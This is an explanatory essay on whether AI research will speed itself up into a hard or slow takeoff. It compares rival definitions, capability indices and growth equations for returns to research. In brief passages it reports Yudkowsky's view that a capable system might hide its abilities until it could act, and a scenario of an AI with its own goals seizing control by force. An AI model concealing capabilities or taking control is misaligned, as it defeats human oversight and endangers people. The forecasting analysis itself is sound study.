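# Hard takeoff, slow takeoff and limits to AI progress: the disagreement among researchers and the influence of their social circles

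## The question and the people who argue about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, and researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it so fast that society has little time to respond. Others expect a slow takeoff, in which weaker systems visibly change the world before much stronger ones exist. Still others think that a shortage of computing power or good training data, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, will limit progress. Opinions also differ by employer, discipline and community, which raises the question of how much of the disagreement comes from evidence and how much from researchers' social circles.

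The dispute intensified in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Those models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress.

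Other well-informed people thought that autumn's developments were much less dramatic. In September, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The economist Robin Hanson, writing after the METR report in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, did not take the reported gains at face value. He added that even real gains might not change society much in the near term if they came mostly in mathematics and coding.

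### How people build AI systems

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the program works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment. A procedure compares each prediction with the actual fragment and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write, translate and program, because predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about its subject.

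Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the practice environments for this to video games in which the model collects points. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with much of mathematics and code. It also lets developers manufacture training material, known as synthetic data: a model produces a large supply of mathematics problems, and the developers keep only those whose solutions check out. A training run at the largest companies can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

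All of this requires compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Companies have to divide their chips among the three, because a chip running a model for customers can't test a new training method at the same time.

More compute generally produces a better model, and so does a better method. Software progress is the improvement made with compute held fixed. If a new training recipe reaches last year's level of performance with half the chips, software efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues count improvements in data, algorithms, code and research processes as software progress. Much of the takeoff dispute concerns software because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved model in its next round of research almost immediately.

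An AI researcher has an idea, such as a different mixture of training data, writes the code to try it, starts a small experiment, waits hours or days, finds that a bug has spoiled the result, and starts again. If the idea seems to work, someone has to judge whether the gain will hold in a training run thousands of times larger, and small experiments can be a poor guide to that. People in the field call the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results "research taste". AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Many forecasters now look to research taste for the remaining human contribution, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

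### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, for instance a few hundred programming problems and the percentage a model solves. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. A high score also does not guarantee that a model is useful. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 post on the blog Second Thoughts, notes that by 2018 language models had beaten humans on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

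A combined capability index gets around the first problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Its statistical model gives each AI model *m* a capability $C_m$, gives each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) \approx \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

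Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about one half. Because neighbouring generations of models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale still works when harder benchmarks replace saturated ones.

The drawback is that the index's units are a convention. If models gain twice as many points in one year as in the year before, progress was faster on that index, but the models did not necessarily become useful twice as quickly. This matters for the November argument because METR's doubling is measured in points on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Hanson's list of other people's explanations for the jump includes saturating benchmarks and the tendency of any measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

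METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This is easier to picture than index points, but it also relies on tasks neat enough for a computer to mark. Real research is messier, and Naam bases much of his scepticism on that difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

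"Human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, so it isn't a point on such a scale. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, object that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since current systems far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for the human-level milestone, is vague in the same way. The Indian Express defines it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which is a more demanding standard than matching an average person.

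Superintelligence means ability far beyond the best humans across practically all intellectual work. Forecasters who want testable predictions tend to define narrower milestones. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without AI. Their second milestone, a "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Whether the first leads quickly to the second is disputed. Hanson remembers this as a central disagreement from long ago, over whether skill in a few key areas makes a system good at learning everything else or each area needs its own effort.

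### Sixty years of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for what he thought would follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. A few computer scientists took up the idea in the following decades, including Ray Solomonoff, who wrote equations for it in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this early mathematical literature as little known, and much of the recent modelling starts from economics instead.

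Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea a wider audience in 1993 with an essay on the coming "technological singularity". He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Through the 1990s and early 2000s, people interested in radical future technology argued about the subject mostly on mailing lists such as the Extropians list and SL4, largely outside universities. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Ord cites his 2001 writing for the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which means that AI helps make better AI, which in turn helps more. The discussion later moved to blogs, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong.

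In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the future of AI on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a very fast transition and Hanson a gradual one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that thousands of people followed the debate, including the post's writer. It compares the debate's standing among transhumanists, people who hope to go beyond human limits through technology, to that of the Scopes trial.

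Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this material into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached academics, technology executives and the general press. Four years later Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff speeds", which revived some of Hanson's case for gradual change and added new arguments. Christiano replaced Hanson as the best-known gradualist in these circles, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon and calling for a pause.

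The AI companies had links to this world from early on. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In the 2020s the companies took up the subject themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2026 Altman and Elon Musk each declared that the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, replied that none of them had defined the word. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, The Week reports.

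### Who takes part

Academic machine-learning researchers are the professors, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students who publish at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. For a long time, many of them regarded an intelligence explosion as science fiction, and many still reject the idea. Even so, ICML scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

Company researchers build the most capable models and use them before anyone else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. It uses "frontier AI company" only for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academics interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

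The rationalist community formed around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members were interested in clear reasoning and, from the start, in the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruism is a separate movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two share members, donors and neighbourhoods, particularly in Berkeley and Oxford, and together they have supplied much of the money and staff for research on AI risk.

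Most economists joined the takeoff debate later. They brought the theory of economic growth, which already had equations for how research effort produces new ideas and how ideas become harder to find. Several mathematical models on both sides adapt those equations.

Professional forecasters put probabilities and dates on events and, ideally, check how accurate they were. Some are generalists, called "superforecasters" because of their records in forecasting tournaments on world affairs. Others, such as the AI Futures Project, specialise in AI. A generalist who predicts elections and wars well may not predict technology well, and an AI specialist may work entirely among people who already share one view of AI.

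These groups overlap. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, the university computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek, who lists affiliations with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Another economist, Alex Imas, joined Google DeepMind to study the economics of AGI. Ord is a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and now publishes mathematics about AI growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a team inside an organisation that Christiano founded, so when its report helped to change forecasters' minds in November, the news spread partly between people who already knew each other.

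The overlap also makes the groups harder to compare. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, seven worked at a frontier company and four more had left one; nine were in academia, and the rest were in other firms or nonprofits. The researchers invited 182 people and wanted a wide range of views, but ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Because the field is so small, researchers looking for people who have thought hard about takeoff will often find them through someone who already has an opinion on it.

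## What counts as a hard or a slow takeoff

Bostrom and Christiano use "slow takeoff" to mean very different things. Bostrom's lasts decades or centuries. In Christiano's, the world economy doubles within four years and may soon afterwards double within one, which would be faster growth than any in recorded history. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* criticizes the continued use of "slow" for something that may be faster than "fast", and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard".

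The terms are confusing partly because people use a single word, such as "hard" or "slow", to answer four questions: how long the transition lasts, whether it includes a jump, whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest, and when the transition begins.

### Duration, jumps, leads and dates

A takeoff's duration is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to a much higher one. It depends heavily on which two levels a writer picks.

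A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump, because a smooth curve can still be steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden step in what AI can do, or in the rate at which its abilities grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

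Whether progress looks smooth also depends on whether people plot an AI's capability or its effect on society. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The growth rate is constant, but the rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. A short takeoff makes such a lead more likely because rivals have less time to catch up, but two companies a few weeks apart could still go through a short takeoff almost together. A wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, separately records whether several people's scenarios include an intelligence explosion, a jump and a dominant project. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff has all three, and Christiano's slow takeoff has only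 the explosion. The entry for Kokotajlo, which combines several scenarios, has an explosion and a dominant project but no jump, and neither "hard" nor "slow" describes that combination well.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speeds, which concern what happens afterwards. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 and a thirty-year takeoff, or human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of a week.

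The two forecasts affect each other. Tom Davidson worked through the connection in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If human-level AI needs relatively little computing power, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is also faster, because the gap between weaker systems and human-level AI is smaller. But if the amount of computing power it needs is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings human-level AI earlier, because the weaker systems that precede it do more to speed up research.

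A "slow" takeoff can therefore mean that the large effects of AI come sooner. Yudkowsky thought this point misleading in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He replied that people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected those effects to come later, counting from the present. They expected them early only in relation to superintelligence, whose date was itself in dispute.

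### The main definitions

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start at nearly the same point but count days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow. They also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which might come long after superintelligence.

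Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. His test uses the world economy and doesn't mention human-level AI at all. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In symbols, let $Y(t)$ be world output at time $t$, in years, and let $T$ be the start of the first one-year doubling. The takeoff is slow if there is some earlier time $s$ for which

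$$s+4\le T \quad\text{and}\quad Y(s+4)\ge 2\,Y(s).$$

Without the first condition, any four-year period containing the one-year doubling would qualify, as long as output didn't fall in the other three years. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of about 3%. If output never doubles in a single year, the test doesn't apply, and there has been no takeoff in Christiano's sense.

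Passing this test does not guarantee much warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do anything a human worker can, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total rose from about 101 to 200, just short of a doubling. A little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years, and to three-quarters a year later.

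Davidson's definition starts earlier than Bostrom's. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from changing their workflows to use AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people doing those tasks. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

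Davidson's best guess for the interval was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the interval ended. His interval therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so one forecaster may say "three years" and another "under a year" while expecting the same future.

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* also turns Christiano's idea into a ratio between the lengths of successive doublings of world output. If one doubling takes eight years and the next takes two, the ratio is 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. By his figures, the last five doublings, since 1913, all had ratios below 2. One of his examples is a series of doublings lasting 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. It is fast by this measure because it contains a ratio of 4, but it passes Christiano's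 four-year test for a slow takeoff because the two-year doubling fits inside the four years before the final one.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal views, proposed a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input in making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. Strong recursion means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

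He regards METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. One of his reasons is that METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers and managers specified them. This inference is shaky because METR was describing the tasks that the models got better at, which reveals little about who directed the research. His conclusion may well be right, though. Lifland and colleagues, who are far more alarmed, also treated AI that could replace a whole research staff as a future development, which they placed in 2027.

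Weak recursion is defined by who controls the research, so it doesn't imply a slow takeoff. Ball thinks it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen so far. The distinction matters to him because he wants people to keep control of the research while continuing to use AI in it. The boundary will be hard to draw in practice, because an AI system might propose a hundred experiments, run them all and recommend a new design, which a manager then approves without the time or knowledge to question it.

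### One history under every definition

Suppose that in January 2028 the leading company's AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In January 2031 it reaches 100%, and the company lets it plan and run the development of its successors. Superintelligence follows in October 2031, after nine months of steady improvement without any sudden jump. A rival company is four months behind throughout.

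Outside the two companies, governments license the new systems cautiously, and factories and power stations take years to build. World output doubles over the eight years from 2028 to 2035, growing by an average of 9% a year. It then doubles in four years (2036–2039, at 19% a year), in two years (2040–2041, at 41% a year) and in one year (2042). By the start of 2042, AI does almost all productive work. The table applies each definition to these invented events.

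| Definition | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human-level AI to superintelligence | Nine months | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, ending with superintelligence | Nine months | Fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, ending when AI does almost all productive work | Eleven years | Slow |
| Christiano: a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Four-year doubling in 2036–2039, one-year doubling in 2042 | Slow |
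| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years | Equal to his best guess |
| Ball: who plans and carries out the research | People with AI's help until January 2031, then AI | Weak, then strong recursion |

Changing one detail at a time shows how independent these results are. If superintelligence took nine days instead of nine months, the takeoff would be fast on Bostrom's scale but still slow on Christiano's test. If it took nine months, but regulators held economic growth at 3% until the end of 2041 and output then doubled in a year, the takeoff would be fast on Christiano's test but still moderate on Bostrom's scale. And if the company's human researchers had kept choosing the goals and planning the work after January 2031, the recursion would have stayed weak even if no dates changed.

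The rival's four-month delay could also matter a lot or very little. When the leading company reaches superintelligence, its rival has had human-level AI for five months. Whether the leader can gain a decisive advantage in its remaining four months depends on how quickly superintelligence could produce, for example, new weapons, which can't be determined from the dates or growth figures.

### Why capability and economic change can come apart

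The fictional company had superintelligence while the world economy was growing by roughly 9% a year. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". He considers impact more important but harder to forecast, because more things affect it.

Several obstacles can keep a capable model from producing economic growth. The company that built it may keep it to itself for legal or strategic reasons, or lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. Customers have to reorganise their work. Some industries need a regulator's permission. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives this last obstacle as the reason Yudkowsky said, in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

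The need for physical equipment is another obstacle. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant architects can't build a house without materials and machinery. In the growth model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, infinite cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. The exact factor depends on the model's assumptions, but this limit is why a tenfold increase in the number of AI workers might not even double the size of the economy.

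History gives some reason to expect delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, compares AI with the electrification of American factories. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since companies deliver AI over existing networks, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own introduction.

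Economic change could even be faster than the change in AI abilities. Davidson notes that if each generation of AI is easier to adopt than the last, the delays shrink and the economic effects arrive closer together. In the extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until an AI system with its own goals takes control by force. People could not foresee this from growth figures, and Davidson acknowledges more generally that economic signs may appear only after dangerous abilities exist.

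One can therefore consistently expect human-level AI soon and a slow transformation afterwards. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right. Hanson's suggestion that Anthropic's gains might not change society much in the near term is also about impact, and could hold even if the gains are large.

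The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that this combination of short timelines and slow transformation is now common among people who don't worry much about catastrophe from AI. She adds that those with the shortest timelines often have a milder version of AGI in mind, so the takeoffs they predict look longer partly because they measure them from an earlier point.

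Cotra's own yardstick is progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would take place in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in mid-2028. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes. The resulting superintelligence then achieves centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve so quickly until machines have also automated the physical work behind it, including making chips. People would see new factories and robots before the acceleration, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research only modestly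 faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

### Which disagreements are about words

A simple way to find out whether forecasters disagree about more than wording is to ask them how likely they think each dated event is, without using labels such as "hard" or "slow". Whether nine months is "fast" or "moderate" is purely a matter of wording, and so is whether takeoff begins with AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks or all of them. If two forecasters give the same probabilities for the events of 2028 to 2042 in the invented history, they agree, even if they label the takeoff differently.

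Yudkowsky and Christiano predict different economic growth in the years before superintelligence, so better definitions can't settle their disagreement. When they discussed the economic test, Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, and he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. This was partly because he expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy, and partly because he expected a sufficiently clever system to hide its abilities until it could act on them. Christiano expects weaker AI to be useful enough to transform the economy before much stronger AI exists.

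Other disputes also remain when they are restated as plain predictions. RAND's report acknowledges that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Cotra's fast and slow views start from the same AI in the same year but predict different rates of progress, because they make different assumptions about how far software can improve while the supply of chips and machinery stays nearly the same.

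## The argument that AI research will speed itself up

Cotra's fast scenario, in which AI first improves its own software, relies on an argument that goes back to Good. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010. His version relies on an assumption that Good left unstated, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) treated this as a question about returns on investment: how much more ability does a system gain by spending its existing ability on improving itself? Taken together, these versions of the argument need four premises:

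1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research effort yields better AI.
3. The gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power, holds the process back.

If all four hold, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Good's "unquestionably" assumes a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI could take over the research completely and still produce no explosion, because ideas might become too hard to find or the loop might run into a bottleneck. The nine economists call progress that keeps speeding itself up "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite by a fixed date.

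### Can AI choose what to try?

A company can have AI write all its code and still depend on people to choose the experiments. Suppose those choices make up a fifth of the research work and AI does everything else instantly. Research would then go five times as fast, and better coding models would not speed it up further.

Research judgement is probably harder to automate than execution, because it may take months to find out whether an idea works, and a company does few full-sized training runs to learn from.

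The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has drawn a comparison with mathematics that gives some reason to doubt that people will keep this advantage. Mathematicians also need a sense of which approach is worth a month's work, and nobody has written down rules for it. Models have become much better at mathematics anyway, by practising on problems with checkable answers. A model that saw the results of enough experiments might likewise learn to recognise promising ones.

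The comparison is weakest on how much computation checking takes. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing whether a new model design works at full size can take an enormous training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where checking takes little computation, such as making existing models run faster, and less with the basic design of new ones.

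The evidence they collect only partly fits the idea that AI is good at execution but has poor taste. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones. Both results are encouraging for automation, but making better individual decisions is a smaller achievement than setting a project's direction, and raters can misjudge ideas that nobody has tried. Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Recent models still fail at most complex debugging problems.

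If AI becomes good enough to do AI research, companies could run many copies of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the whole job may be very inefficient. If they needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the computing needed to fall quickly once such systems exist, so this inefficiency would delay a large AI workforce more than prevent it.

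### What extra effort improves

Doubling the number of researchers usually produces less than twice the progress, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The effect could be worse for AI, since a million copies of one model may well produce the same ideas.

A more serious objection is that the extra effort might improve only part of the system. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half its computing power, and automated researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computing use to zero, the system would still need half as much computing power as before, so its overall efficiency could at most double.

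Some areas also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses half of its chips' computing capacity, better code can run it at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly exhausts the gains in one area and progress slows until AI can work on the next.

The resulting AI might also be better at AI research without being much better at anything else. A model that excels at tasks with checkable answers could keep improving training code while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. The economists think acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. A narrow system might still make discoveries that help with other tasks, such as how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning after its release, but no one has good evidence on how likely that is.

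The usual mathematical models understate the effect of research in one respect, because they include the number of AI researchers a company can run but leave out any improvement in how intelligent each one is. Ord therefore describes them as models of a "labour explosion", and as something of a lower bound, since the AI could put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

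### Do ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply?

Economists have long known that sustaining progress takes more and more research. A 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The easy discoveries are made first, so later ones are harder. AI research is unusual because the systems it produces can help with further research.

Forethought uses a toy example to show how these opposing effects combine. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes four, the pace stays the same,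 because two researchers write four papers in the two months that one researcher needed to write two.

The general version adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be software efficiency and $E$ research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding: at λ = 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much, and at lower values they do less than that. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

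$$g_A = \theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

For steady growth, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If $g_E$ is the growth rate of effort, this requires $\lambda g_E=\beta g_A$, and so

$$r=\frac{g_A}{g_E}=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $r$, the return to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An $r$ of 2 means that doubling all the research ever done would double efficiency twice. Under steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as current effort.

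Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to $A$. Substituting $A$ for $E$ in the growth rate gives

$$g_A\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if $r$ is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the previous one. The table shows what happens when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

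| Return to research, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |

At $r$ = 2 the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 20.5 months. This comes from using the equation beyond the range where it could be true. The seventeenth doubling would take less than a day, far less time than a large training run. Long before then, something missing from the equation would limit progress, such as the duration of an experiment or the efficiency of the best possible algorithm. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. An $r$ above 1 does predict acceleration over some range, but the equation doesn't show how wide that range is.

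Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1. Forethought considers a case where full automation shortens the first doubling to one month and $r$ is 0.7. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows, but software would still become about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year.

The threshold also matters less over a few doublings than in the long run. If the first doubling takes six months and there is no crowding, a 32-fold gain takes about 27 months when $r$ is 1.1 and about 35 months when it is 0.9. Progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second, but people living through it might have trouble telling which case they were in.

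The main published estimates of $r$ come from a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI. Forethought reports their central estimate for computer vision as 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic puzzles.

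The estimate for computer chess, which has the most readily available data, was below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The chess and vision estimates are therefore each compatible with either acceleration or no acceleration.

None of these fields closely matches language models. The vision estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their quality. It also measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the loop in the equation depends on how much is needed to run one. Computing power was growing throughout, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from better-equipped experiments. This would make the estimate of $r$ too high for a future with a fixed number of chips. The estimate could also be too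 low, because measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, which have done more than cheaper computing to make AI useful.

Forethought concludes that $r$ is probably above 1, partly because preliminary work at Epoch suggested it is at least as high for language models as for vision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems fairer given the intervals. Chan and colleagues say only that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible.

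### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The growth model assumes that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers need chips for their experiments, and a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. This compute bottleneck is probably the most important objection to an explosion through software alone.

Economists describe the problem with a constant-elasticity production function. Let $K$ be the computing power available for experiments, $L$ the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and $F$ the effective research effort they produce together. With equal weights on the two inputs,

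$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

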